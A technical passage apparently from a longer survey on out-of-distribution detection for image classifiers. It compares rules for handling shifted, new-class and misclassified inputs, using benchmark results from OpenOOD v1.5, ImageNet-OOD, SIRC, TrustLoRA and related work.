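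The COVID benchmark also departs from the rule it is meant to test. It counts 544 CT images from a COVID dataset as new-class inputs, but by class alone they are shifted inputs, since a CT scan can show an infected patient just as an X-ray can. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, has the same problem. It includes a classifier that distinguishes Alzheimer's patients from healthy people on MRI scans, and it counts CT scans of the same people, with the same two labels, as near-OOD because the classifier was likely to be unreliable on them. That seems sensible, but it means rejecting inputs based on how well the classifier is expected to do, which full-spectrum detection is not supposed to consider.

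### Larger tests on ImageNet

In 2023, *OpenOOD v1.5* applied the full-spectrum test to ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. The ordinary inputs were 45,000 test photographs. The shifted inputs were 30,000 cartoons, sketches and other renditions (ImageNet-R), 10,000 pictures with corruptions such as blur (ImageNet-C) and 10,000 newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2).

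When the shifted inputs were added to the group to accept, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points. MSP fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. MOS, which sorts the classes into broad groups before choosing among them, fell the least, from 72.85% to 66.17%. According to Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, whose own detector appears below, the 2023 *ImageNet-OOD* experiments also showed that existing detectors were susceptible to covariate shift.

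MSP does worse on the shifted inputs than its merged score suggests. When two groups of inputs to accept are compared with the same inputs to reject, the merged AUROC is the average of the two groups' AUROCs, weighted by group size. Ordinary inputs make up 45,000 of the 95,000 pictures here. If MSP gets 76.02% on those and 60.79% overall, it must get about 47% on the shifted ones, slightly worse than guessing. The same calculation gives MOS about 60% on the shifted inputs.

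Training on a wider variety of pictures helped somewhat. AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of altered versions of each picture, raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC to 63.14%. It raised the near-OOD AUROC of another score, SHE, from 61.21% to 69.66%, the best near-OOD result on the full-spectrum benchmark at the time.

More recent scores for this kind of classifier still perform worse when shifted inputs must be accepted. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes sorting a picture's last-layer features by size and replacing them with average values from the training data before computing a score. On NINCO, a hand-picked set of new-class pictures, this method scored 82.5% to MSP's 80.0% when the test left out shifted inputs. When the test included shifted inputs in the group to accept, the method scored 63.2% to MSP's 64.9%. It still beat MSP on all three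 far-OOD sets.

A detector trained to ignore backgrounds had a similar problem. In *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to replace the object in each training picture while leaving much of the rest unchanged. They then trained a network to tell the originals from the altered versions, so that it would rely on the object. On a 200-class part of ImageNet, its near-OOD AUROC was 88.4%, five points above MSP. With shifted inputs, its AUROC was only 58.2%, though still higher than MSP's.

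### Detectors that use language

The most promising results come from CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with the names of the classes and picks the closest match. This might make it less sensitive to style, since the word "dog" fits a sketch as well as a photograph.

In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) tested nine detectors based on CLIP. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that close relatives ended up on opposite sides. For example, a detector had to accept dalmatians and reject Great Pyrenees. When they added shifted pictures, every detector's AUROC fell by 3.7 to 7.3 points. The best detector dropped from 81.0% to 75.1%, and the ranking of the detectors hardly changed.

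These drops are smaller than most of those in *OpenOOD v1.5*, but CLIP may not be the only reason. Noda and colleagues added shifted pictures both to the group to accept and to the group to reject, so detectors were tested on sketches of Great Pyrenees as well as sketches of dalmatians. *OpenOOD v1.5* added them only to the group to accept, so detectors that mistook an unusual style for a new class made systematic mistakes. The older test is harder for those detectors, but Noda and colleagues' test better isolates the ability to recognize new classes.

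Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterMine*, got better results with a much larger CLIP model. Their method groups the training pictures by appearance and finds, for each group, the dictionary word that its pictures match most often. These words become the familiar list, and the other words in a dictionary of about 79,000 nouns and adjectives become the unfamiliar list. With h for the picture's features, z for a word's features and τ for a constant that sets how sharply the score favors the closest matches, the score is:

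S(x) = Σ_familiar exp(h·z/τ) / (Σ_familiar exp(h·z/τ) + Σ_unfamiliar exp(h·z/τ))

The score is close to one when the picture matches familiar words much better than unfamiliar ones. Adaloglou and colleagues tested each shifted set separately instead of merging it with the ordinary inputs. The last column gives the share of new-class pictures that the filter accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar-class pictures.

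| Inputs to accept | Average AUROC | New-class pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 94.6% | 25% |
| New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 92.7% | 32% |
| Sketches | 92.5% | 31% |
| Cartoons and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 90.8% | 38% |
| Corrupted pictures (ImageNet-C) | 88.9% | 49% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 86.8% | 43% |

Replacing photographs with sketches lowers AUROC by only two points. This is good evidence that a detector can find new classes without rejecting most unfamiliar styles, although CLIP's training data probably explains part of the result. CLIP learned from a huge number of captioned pictures that probably included many drawings, so sketches may be less unfamiliar to it than to a classifier trained only on ImageNet photographs.

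In a harder test, all the inputs to accept are unusual, and all the inputs to reject are ordinary photographs of other classes. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes such a test and reports strong results for a method that checks an object's parts and how they fit together. The full version processes about one picture per second, compared with 89 for a simple CLIP score, but a faster variant is nearly as fast as the simple score.

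### Errors that a perfect filter lets through

The main objection to accepting every input from a familiar class is that the classifier may get it wrong, and better detectors do not solve this problem. ResNet-50 with ordinary training correctly classified 54.35% of the 95,000 familiar-class pictures in the combined set in *OpenOOD v1.5*. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all of these pictures, including about 43,000 that the classifier got wrong.

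Most of those errors are on shifted inputs. The classifier got 76.18% of the ordinary photographs right but 54.35% overall, so it must have got about 35% of the shifted pictures right.

Noda and colleagues' test on real camera-trap pictures gave a more extreme result. The detector with the best AUROC, 78.7%, used CLIP without further training. CLIP correctly named only 7.6% of the animals from familiar species at the camera locations in the training data, and 14.7% at new locations. An ecologist who used CLIP with a perfect filter for new species would still get the wrong name for at least 85% of the familiar animals.

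These figures limit the arguments for full-spectrum detection. Generalizing beyond the training data means getting new kinds of input right. ResNet-50 got roughly 65% of the shifted pictures wrong, so it had not generalized to them, and rejecting them would have discarded no correct answers. The comparison with a person has a similar limit, because a doctor may be sure that a shadow on an X-ray is one of two familiar diseases and still ask a colleague which one it is.

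The drop in AUROC is also harder to interpret. Since the classifier is wrong about roughly two-thirds of the shifted inputs, many of MSP's low scores on them may be useful warnings.

### Whose job it is to fix errors

Defenders can reply that errors on known classes are a problem of classification rather than OOD detection. *OpenOOD v1.5* sets two goals for a complete system: to tell whether an input's class is on the list and, if it is, to name the class correctly. Only the first is specific to OOD detection. The two kinds of failure also have different remedies. If the camera traps keep photographing an animal that is not on the list, the ecologists need to add a class. If the classifier keeps labeling foggy deer as elk, they need more labeled pictures of deer in fog.

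On this view, a filter that rejects both kinds of input makes it harder to tell what went wrong. Suppose an update cuts the wrong answers that reach the user from 120 to 90. The classifier may have improved, or the filter may have become better at spotting new classes, and the engineers cannot tell which from the total.

Noda and colleagues' results show that a model can get better at classifying familiar species while getting worse at detecting new ones. On pictures from new camera locations, training CLIP's text prompts with 16 examples per class raised its accuracy from 14.7% to 41.4%. With the same scoring method, the AUROC for detecting new species fell from 76.4% to 71.4%. An engineer who looked only at the total number of errors could miss this decline in detection.

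Researchers can measure how well a score detects new classes separately from how well it detects classifier errors. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compares new-class inputs only with ordinary inputs that the classifier gets right, so flagging ordinary errors does not improve a score's result. A separate test measures how well each score detects those errors.

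But the same reasoning counts against merging ordinary and shifted inputs, as full-spectrum tests do. A low AUROC on the merged group could mean that the detector misses new classes or that it rejects familiar ones in unusual styles. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore recommend analyzing detection and generalization separately. They add that in medicine, where training data are often scarce, detecting a shift may be more useful than trying to make the classifier robust to it. In one of their benchmarks, the classifier identifies surgical instruments in video of gallbladder operations, and the shifted inputs are frames full of smoke.

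The division of labor is a good rule for developing and testing a system, but it does not help the person who receives a wrong answer. Retraining may prevent the next error, but once the classifier has made a prediction, the system can only accept or withhold it.

Engineers could handle the two tasks separately by running one detector for new classes and another for likely errors, and sending an input to a person if either one flags it. They would know why the system rejected each input, and the ecologists could look only at the pictures the first detector flagged. But the system as a whole would aim to reject the same inputs as unified open-set recognition. According to *OODBench* (2026), recent research has already been moving from detecting new categories towards detecting misclassified inputs.

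## The case for judging each input by whether the model gets it right

A filter meant to keep wrong answers from users should reject the inputs the classifier gets wrong and accept the rest. Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups arrived at this rule from different starting points and gave it different names.

### One rule under several names

Kim and colleagues wanted a system that asks its user to step in when the model's confidence is too low. They argued that, for this purpose, errors on familiar classes and answers on new classes are the same problem. But methods built to detect one often did badly at detecting the other. Outlier exposure, for example, trains the network on extra pictures from outside its classes, so that it learns to spread its probability evenly across those classes when a picture is unfamiliar. On a benchmark with 40 familiar classes, this raised the AUROC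 from 75% to 96% for telling ordinary pictures from street numbers. But the network's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 72.9%, and its errors on ordinary pictures became harder to detect.

Kim and colleagues graded both tasks at once with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, they ranked all the inputs by score, accepted the top one, then the top two, and so on, each time noting what share of the accepted answers were wrong. The AURC is the average of these shares, so lower is better. They preferred it to AUROC because two classifiers make different mistakes, so each has a different set of inputs to reject. The best method by this measure was Deep Ensemble, which averages the predictions of five networks and has no mechanism specifically for handling new classes. It raised accuracy to 79.5%, so one way to do well under this rule is to classify more inputs correctly.

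Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, asked why anyone wants to detect new-class inputs. If the purpose is to protect the quality of the predictions, a system loses nothing by rejecting an input from a familiar class that the classifier would have got wrong. They assign a penalty of 0 to an accepted right answer, β to an accepted error on a familiar class, and 1 − β to an accepted new-class input, where β is between 0 and 1. The filter should keep the average penalty of the inputs it accepts as low as possible.

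This goal can change which score looks best. The energy score, a popular alternative to MSP, adds up the exponentials of all the logits and takes the logarithm. On a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, it beat MSP at telling ordinary pictures from pictures of plants and animals in new classes. But Xia and Bouganis found that it was no better when the ordinary pictures were limited to those the network got right. Its advantage came from giving higher scores to ordinary pictures that the network got wrong, which improves results on a test for new classes but would also let more errors reach the user.

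Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, studied runtime monitors, which discard unsafe predictions in systems such as drones and self-driving cars. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the true answer. A perfect monitor rejects every input the model gets wrong, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. They see OOD detection as only a stand-in for this task. A stand-in makes sense when nobody can measure the real goal directly, but researchers with a labeled test set can check which predictions are wrong.

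It is also hard to define which inputs fall outside the training distribution. Guérin and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and made the test pictures brighter in three steps. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Anyone who wants to reject shifted inputs has to decide at which step a picture stops belonging to the training distribution, and there is no natural place to draw that line. A monitor that aims only to catch errors doesn't need one. Rejecting all the brightened pictures at the first step would discard about four right answers for every error it stopped, while doing so at the last step would stop more errors than it discarded right answers.

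Guérin and colleagues include shifted inputs in their tests, as do Averly and Chao. Guérin and colleagues use brightened, blurred and pixelated pictures, alongside new classes and pictures altered to fool the network. Kim and colleagues, Xia and Bouganis, and Cen and colleagues use only ordinary and new-class inputs. Their results support rejecting errors on ordinary photographs but are not direct evidence about sketches. Leaving out shifted inputs was common at the time. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* names only a few exceptions in earlier work, including a study with corrupted images and one on question answering in an unfamiliar domain.

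### Moving the wrong answers to the other side

Cen and colleagues measured how much the choice of rule matters when the classifier and the score stay the same. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, took new-class pictures from TinyImageNet, and scored every picture with MSP. They then compared the three groups of pictures in pairs.

| Groups compared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correct ordinary against new-class | 84.69% |
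| Correct ordinary against misclassified ordinary | 85.68% |
| Misclassified ordinary against new-class | 50.64% |

MSP is fairly good at telling right answers from either kind of wrong answer, but it puts misclassified and new-class pictures in almost random order. In the usual test, a filter should accept every ordinary picture. The network got 73.28% of them right, so the AUROC against new-class pictures is a weighted average:

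0.7328 × 84.69% + 0.2672 × 50.64% = 75.59%

More than a quarter of the pictures to accept are ones that MSP cannot distinguish from the pictures to reject. If the filter should reject misclassified pictures instead, 2,672 of them join the 10,000 new-class pictures on the other side, and MSP only has to tell both groups from the right answers:

(10,000 × 84.69% + 2,672 × 85.68%) / 12,672 = 84.90%

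No picture's score has changed, but the AUROC rises by more than nine points because a much easier comparison has replaced the near-random one in the calculation.

This suggests that MSP responds to the chance of an error more than to the novelty of a class. It isn't evidence that the new rule is the right one, since changing how a method is evaluated can raise its measured performance without improving the method. Other scores behaved similarly, as did networks that classify video clips.

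The calculation also helps interpret reported progress in detecting new classes. With more varied training pictures and longer training, Cen and colleagues raised the network's accuracy from 59.41% to 73.28%. Its AUROC on the usual test rose by seven points, but its AUROC for distinguishing correctly classified pictures from new-class ones rose by only three. Most of the apparent improvement in detecting new classes came from fewer misclassifications among the pictures the network was supposed to accept.

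### A score that keeps both kinds of information

A filter that rejects both kinds of error needs a score that detects new classes better than MSP does without getting worse at detecting mistakes on familiar ones. Xia and Bouganis built one, called SIRC, by combining two scores. S₁ is the MSP or a similar score that reflects how sure the classifier is. S₂ ignores the classes and measures how typical the network's internal features are. One version looks at how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary. The combined score is:

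C = −(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁)(1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

S₁ᵐᵃˣ is the highest value S₁ can take, which is 1 for MSP. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average S₂ on ordinary inputs, and b to one divided by that standard deviation. For a picture with an average S₂, the second bracket is then about 1.05, so C ranks such pictures almost exactly as MSP does. For a picture whose S₂ is five standard deviations below average, the bracket is about 8.4. If the classifier gives that picture an MSP of 95%, C ranks it level with an average-S₂ picture whose MSP is 60%.

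Cen and colleagues later tested this version of SIRC on a network that classifies TinyImageNet pictures, with CIFAR-100 supplying the new classes. Compared with MSP, SIRC raised the AUROC for telling correctly classified pictures from new-class pictures from 85.6% to 91.1%, while the AUROC for telling them from misclassified pictures stayed at 88.8%. So the two goals don't always conflict, at least when the familiar pictures are ordinary.

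### The rival rules as special cases

To decide what to do with shifted inputs, Averly and Chao give each test input x with true class y a second label z, which is +1 if the classifier's output f(x) equals y and −1 if it does not. A perfect filter accepts exactly the inputs with z = +1. Computing z requires the true class, so researchers can do it for a test set, but a deployed filter must estimate z from a score.

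They then argue that the older rules are special cases of this one. Rejecting every shifted input matches z only if the classifier gets every ordinary input right and every shifted input wrong, while full-spectrum detection matches z only if the classifier gets every input in both groups right. The dispute about sketches then becomes a question of how accurate the classifier is on sketches, which anyone with enough labeled sketches can measure.

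The argument applies only to people who think the filter's job is to stop errors. Ecologists who look for a 92nd species want the filter to find new species, so they are not assuming that their classifier is perfect on the other 91. Anthony and colleagues would discard even a right answer on an inked photograph if it was right by luck, so they are not assuming that their classifier fails on every such photograph. But many people defend the blanket rules as safety measures, and the argument is awkward for them because they have to say which of the two imaginary classifiers theirs resembles.

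### Two classifiers on the same pictures

Real classifiers can be far from both. Averly and Chao tested a standard ResNet-50 and CLIP-ResNet50 on four sets of shifted pictures. CLIP-ResNet50 is a CLIP model of similar design that had the ImageNet class names but was not trained on ImageNet pictures. The last two columns of the table show how many of the shifted pictures an MSP filter accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary pictures.

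| Shifted pictures | ResNet-50 right | CLIP-ResNet50 right | ResNet-50 accepted | CLIP-ResNet50 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 72.4% | 59.5% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 24.1% | 35.5% | 65.7% | 78.4% |
| Cartoons and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 36.2% | 60.6% | 71.6% | 92.3% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 0.0% | 22.8% | 81.5% | 89.5% |

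On the 30,000 pictures in ImageNet-R, rejecting everything would discard about 10,900 right answers from ResNet-50 and 18,200 from CLIP-ResNet50. Accepting everything would let through about 19,100 errors from ResNet-50 and 11,800 from CLIP-ResNet50. If losing a right answer is as bad as accepting an error, it is better to reject every picture with ResNet-50 and accept every picture with CLIP-ResNet50. Even then, the decision is wrong for more than a third of the pictures with each model.

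The kind of shift matters as much as the model. ResNet-50 beats CLIP-ResNet50 on new photographs and loses to it on the other three sets. ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A is the only case in the table where rejecting every input discards no correct predictions. This is expected, because ImageNet-A is a collection of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong with high confidence. CLIP-ResNet50 gets 22.8% of the same photographs right.

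A larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, got 87.7% of the renditions right, so rejecting them all would discard about seven right answers for every error it prevented. Accepting them all would let through about 3,700 errors, and the same model got only 59.6% of sketches right. Better models weaken the case for rejecting every shifted input, but these results don't yet justify accepting them all.

The last two columns of the table show that rejecting all shifted pictures is difficult in practice. MSP misses 71.6% of renditions with ResNet-50 and 92.3% with CLIP-ResNet50. CLIP-ResNet50 generalizes better and is also more confident on unfamiliar styles, so its confidence is less useful for detecting the change.

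Averly and Chao take this as a further reason to judge each input by whether the model gets it right. However, the same filter is also poor at catching the model's errors. CLIP-ResNet50 gets 39.4% of the renditions wrong, and the filter rejects only 7.7% of all renditions. Even if every rejected input were an error, about four in five errors would get through.

Part of the trouble is the threshold. A filter that must accept 95% of all ordinary pictures has to accept many that the classifier gets wrong, and those tend to have low scores. Averly and Chao propose accepting 95% of the ordinary pictures that the classifier gets right, which allows a higher threshold. With ResNet-50, the filter then rejected more new-class pictures with all five scores they tested, and MSP improved the most. The filter also rejected more ordinary pictures, but the classifier had misclassified most of the additional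 ones.

### Training for both kinds of failure

The work described so far mostly takes a trained classifier and looks for a good score. Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *TrustLoRA*, instead keep MSP as the score and change the network. They adopt the same rule as Averly and Chao, and their work is motivated by a conflict between its parts. When they trained a network with outlier exposure to detect new classes, its errors on corrupted pictures became harder to detect.

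One proposed explanation is that training a network to classify altered inputs conflicts with training it to reject unknown classes. The network should move a noisy picture of a dog closer to other dogs to classify it correctly, but move a picture of an unknown animal away from every familiar class to reject it. Because the network may represent the two pictures similarly, training on both goals at once can be unstable.

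Zhu and Zhang therefore train for each goal separately and combine the results afterwards. They use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave a layer's trained weights W alone and add a small correction. If x̂ is the layer's input, its output before the next activation becomes:

z = (W + BA)x̂

B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, W has 262,144 entries, while B and A with a rank of 4 have 4,096 in total. TrustLoRA fills A with random values and leaves it fixed, so training changes only the 2,048 entries of B.

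One adapter learns from AugMix, which penalizes the network for giving different probabilities to a picture and to altered copies of it. The other learns from outlier exposure. If Δ stands for the change that an adapter makes to the network, the final change is a weighted average:

Δ = (1 − α)Δ_shift + αΔ_new

Zhu and Zhang use α = 0.5. An engineer who cares more about new classes can raise α without retraining the network, and removing the adapters restores the original network.

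They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 15 kinds of corruption and six sets of new-class pictures, in mixtures with roughly equal numbers of misclassified and new-class inputs. These are the results on CIFAR-100 with the mildest corruption:

| Measure | Plain network | TrustLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on corrupted pictures | 66.1% | 70.3% |
| AUROC, right against wrong corrupted pictures | 84.7% | 84.0% |
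| AUROC, corrupted pictures against new-class pictures | 69.4% | 83.5% |
| AUROC, right answers against all errors | 83.0% | 87.3% |
| AURC (lower is better) | 16.4% | 13.0% |

TrustLoRA improved the overall results through a more accurate classifier and better detection of new classes. But its AUROC for telling a correct shifted input from a wrong one (second row), the measure relevant to the sketch, was slightly worse than the plain network's. On CIFAR-10 that AUROC improved from 88.6% to 91.4%, so the decline may be specific to the harder dataset.

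The need to train the adapters separately is also less clear. Zhu and Zhang compared TrustLoRA with a network they trained on both goals together. With mild corruption on CIFAR-100, TrustLoRA had the better (lower) AURC, at 13.0% against 13.9%. With stronger corruption its AURC was worse, at 14.9% against 14.3%, though its AUROC was still higher. All the shifts in these tests are artificial corruptions such as noise and frost, and a network that handles those may not handle a change of style, such as a pencil drawing.

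*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reuses the phrase "out-of-model-scope" with a different meaning. An input to the aircraft's landing network is in scope if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features that its final stage relies on. If those features are missing, the system should discard the prediction, however confident it looks. This rule judges the basis for an answer rather than whether the answer is correct. It would reject some answers that are right by luck, which model-specific detection accepts, but it could accept an error that the network makes when all the right features are present.

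### Finding the reason for a rejection

One objection to a filter that rejects every kind of error is that engineers cannot tell from a rejection whether to add a class or collect more pictures of an existing one. MSP does little to help sort the rejected inputs, since the 50.64% that Cen and colleagues measured is about chance.

According to Xia and Bouganis, the filter has no need to separate misclassified inputs from new-class ones, because it should reject both. That is true of the immediate decision if the two kinds of error are equally costly. With their costs, the expected cost of accepting an input x is:

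β × P(familiar but misclassified | x) + (1 − β) × P(new class | x)

When β is 0.5, only the total chance of an error matters. But suppose a classifier's list contains only edible mushrooms. Confusing two of them is a small mistake, while giving an edible name to a poisonous mushroom could kill someone, so β should be close to zero. If β is 0.1, a 20% chance of confusing two edible species has an expected loss of 0.02, and a 20% chance that the mushroom is not on the list has an expected loss of 0.18. A good filter might accept the first mushroom and reject the second, so in this case it must predict which kind of error is likely.

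For retraining, the filter doesn't have to identify why an input was rejected if a person looks at it afterward, as usually happens, because the person's label reveals the reason. If an ecologist labels a rejected picture "deer" and deer is on the classifier's list, either the classifier was wrong or the filter rejected a correct prediction. If she labels it "wolverine" and wolverine is not on the list, she has found a new class. Seeing the likely wolverines first would still save her time.

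A second score could put them first, because a network's features seem to contain more information than MSP uses. Cen and colleagues found that misclassified pictures have features more like those of correctly classified pictures than those of new-class pictures, even though their confidence scores are closer to those of new-class pictures. They explain how this can happen using pictures with just two features, s and t.

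| Picture | (s, t) | Uncertainty as −s | Uncertainty as t/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | (2, 2) | −2 | 1 |
| Misclassified | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| New-class | (1, 3) | −1 | 3 |

The first measure of uncertainty separates the right answer from both errors, so an engineer can use it to decide which pictures to reject. The second separates the new class from the two familiar ones, which makes it useful for sorting the rejected pictures afterwards. Both can be computed from the same features.

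Real scores do this less reliably. When Cen and colleagues divided TinyImageNet into familiar and new classes, ODIN separated misclassified pictures from new-class ones with an AUROC of 84.3%. When all of TinyImageNet was familiar and the new classes came from CIFAR-100, ODIN's AUROC was only 47.8%, while the version of SIRC described above reached 73.3%. Neither test included shifted inputs, so they don't show whether a second score could separate a misclassified sketch of a deer from a sketch of an animal outside the familiar classes.

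Even if the deployed filter treats all errors alike, engineers can measure each cause of error separately when they test it. Averly and Chao, for example, report separate results for misclassified ordinary inputs, shifted inputs and new-class inputs.

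## Which line is easier to draw: new class or wrong answer

A filter for new classes has to distinguish a familiar class in a new style from a class that is really new, while a filter for errors has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The second distinction is much easier to make on a labeled test set, because a researcher only has to compare the classifier's output with the label. But it depends on the labels being correct, and the line between right and wrong answers moves whenever the classifier changes.

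### A cat shown to a dog-and-vehicle classifier

If a classifier has only two classes, dog and vehicle, a cat can look like either a new-class input or a shifted one. It looks like a new class because cat is not on the list. But the network only had to learn what animals look like to tell dogs from vehicles, and if it learned only that, the cat is a shifted input, an animal of an unusual kind. Yang and colleagues give this example in *ImageNet-OOD* and call it a "semantically-grounded covariate shift".

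A filter for errors doesn't have to settle what counts as a new class. If the classifier outputs "dog" for a picture of a cat, the filter should reject it, whatever the network learned. This assumes that users take the label literally. If an engineer only wants to count animals and vehicles on a road, and reads "dog" as "animal", the same output is right. But the engineer has to decide what the labels mean before using the classifier, with or without a filter.

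### How the builders of ImageNet-OOD handled unclear cases

Yang and colleagues met this problem when they built ImageNet-OOD, a dataset for testing how well detectors find new classes when the style of the pictures hardly changes. The familiar classes are the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K. The new ones come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K, so both sets of pictures come from the same collection process. Some earlier datasets took new classes from other sources, which let detectors exploit differences in style. Others had new classes that overlapped with the familiar ones, such as one that counted "pastry dough" as new although ImageNet-1K has a class called "dough".

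ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. Yang and colleagues removed four kinds of unclear class, first by using the tree and then by checking by eye.

| Removed | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar classes and everything above or below them in the tree | Frozen dessert | Some of the pictures show ice cream, a familiar class |
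| Everything under "organism" | Herbivore | Some of the pictures show cattle, a familiar class, but the tree does not link the two |
| Classes that fit a broader reading of a familiar class | Cat, if the familiar classes are dog and vehicle | The network may have learned the broader class |
| Classes that are hard to tell from a familiar one by eye | Viola, aqualung | Violas look like violins, and nearly all the aqualung pictures show a scuba diver |

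To get the broader readings, they found the common ancestor of every pair of familiar classes and widened each class to one level below such an ancestor. If the only familiar classes were dog and vehicle, "dog" would widen to something like "animal", which includes cats, so a cat would not count as a new class.

The work took a lot of manual checking. The first two rules left 5,074 candidates, and comparing each with all 1,000 familiar classes would have meant checking about five million pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore considered only classes that share an immediate parent with a familiar one, as "oven" does with "microwave". That left 2,874 candidates and 13,831 pairs. They picked 1,000 classes by hand, removed those that fit a broader reading of a familiar class, and checked the pictures that most resembled those in ImageNet-1K. The finished dataset has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes.

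Leaving out unclear cases makes sense when testing new-class detection, because nobody could say whether a detector had judged them correctly. A deployed filter still has to accept or reject them. For example, the ecologists' camera traps photograph almost only animals, and the organism rule removes every animal from the test. A good score on ImageNet-OOD therefore shows that a detector can find clear examples of new classes, but not that it can handle unclear ones.

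Some of these cases are also hard for a filter that rejects errors. If a person can't tell a viola from a violin in a photograph, the answer "violin" is hard to grade. Others are easy to grade. A picture of ice cream from "frozen dessert" is a problem for a list of new classes, but the answer "ice cream" is right.

### New classes that the classifier's outputs cannot reveal

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic or Covariate?*, argue that the training labels should determine which differences count as semantic. In their model, the pictures of class i form a bell-shaped cluster around a center μᵢ, and all clusters have the same spread. The semantic space S contains every direction in which the centers of the training classes differ:

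S = span(μ₁ − μ₂, μ₂ − μ₃, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ)

All remaining directions form the covariate space. Suppose each picture has just two features, dogs are centered at (2, 1), and vehicles at (−2, 1). The centers differ only in the first feature, so the first feature is semantic and the second is covariate. Long and colleagues prove, under two simplifying assumptions about training, that a trained linear classifier gives no weight to the covariate directions. If cats are centered at (2, −3), the classifier gives them the same range of outputs as dogs, and no score computed from those outputs can separate cats from dogs.

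The proof does not rule out every filter. In this example, a filter that used the second feature would detect that cats are far from all the training data. But a deep network learns its own features, and it may not keep the ones that would reveal a new class.

Long and colleagues tested this with dog breeds from ImageNet. They trained one ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 100 breeds as separate classes. They trained another with the same 100 breeds merged into a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things. They measured how well ten scores could tell pictures of the training breeds from pictures of 26 other breeds. MSP had an AUROC of 73.2% with separate breeds and 50.8% with merged breeds. All ten scores had AUROCs between 48.4% and 52.3% with merged breeds, even though some use the network's internal features. MSP still reached 82.4% on the merged network when the new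 classes were other kinds of object, so the network was not simply a bad one.

The merged network is correct when it accepts a new breed, such as a beagle, and labels it "dog", because "dog" is on its list. A test would be wrong to count beagles as a new class because no training picture had the label "beagle". Long and colleagues therefore propose counting a class as out-of-distribution only if its center is at least a certain distance from every familiar center in the semantic space.

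This makes the test fair to the detector, but a filter would also go unpenalized for accepting the cat at (2, −3), which the classifier calls a dog, and the user would still get a wrong answer. The new definition identifies the new classes a filter can be expected to find, which are not the same as the inputs it should reject. It also requires someone to choose the distance. In a test on artificial data, Long and colleagues moved a new class away from a familiar one in four equal steps, and MSP's AUROC went from 59.1% to 71.7%, 77.0% and 81.0%. No step stands out as the point where the class becomes new.

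The theory covers only linear classifiers and bell-shaped clusters, as the paper acknowledges. The dog-breed experiment suggests that something similar happens in deep networks, but does not prove it.

### Measuring the distance instead

In an earlier paper from the same group, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoid drawing a line. They argue that there is no exact point at which a picture becomes different enough to count as out-of-distribution, just as in the sorites paradox no single grain of sand removed from a heap turns it into something else. Some tests treat "African bush elephant" as new because the familiar list has only "African elephant". Long and colleagues propose measuring how far a picture is from the familiar ones, separately for class and for style.

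They do this with CLIP's features. Captions are easy to edit, so they made sets of three in which one caption differed from the first only in class and another only in style, as with "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and "a sketch of a dog". They then trained a rotation of CLIP's features that puts changes of class in the first half of the numbers and changes of style in the second half. Because CLIP gives a picture and its caption similar features, the rotation also works on pictures. With x for a test picture and x′ for a picture in ImageNet-1K, the two measures are:

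D_class(x) = min over x′ of dist(x_class, x′_class)

D_style(x) = min over x′ of dist(x_style, x′_style)

The researchers divided class distance and style distance into eight levels each and sorted the pictures of ImageNet-21K into the resulting 64 cells. They treated the pictures in each cell as inputs to reject and tested scores on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. MSP's AUROC rose by about 5.6 points with each level of class distance and fell by about two points with each level of style distance. ImageNet-21K contains few extreme styles, so they also generated pictures in styles such as paper cutouts. Many scores rejected more of these generated pictures as the style became stranger.

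The grid describes a detector more fully than a single AUROC, but an engineer still has to decide which of the 64 cells to reject. The grid also depends on how one measures style. Long and colleagues assign exactly half of the numbers to style, which is a convenient choice rather than an empirical finding.

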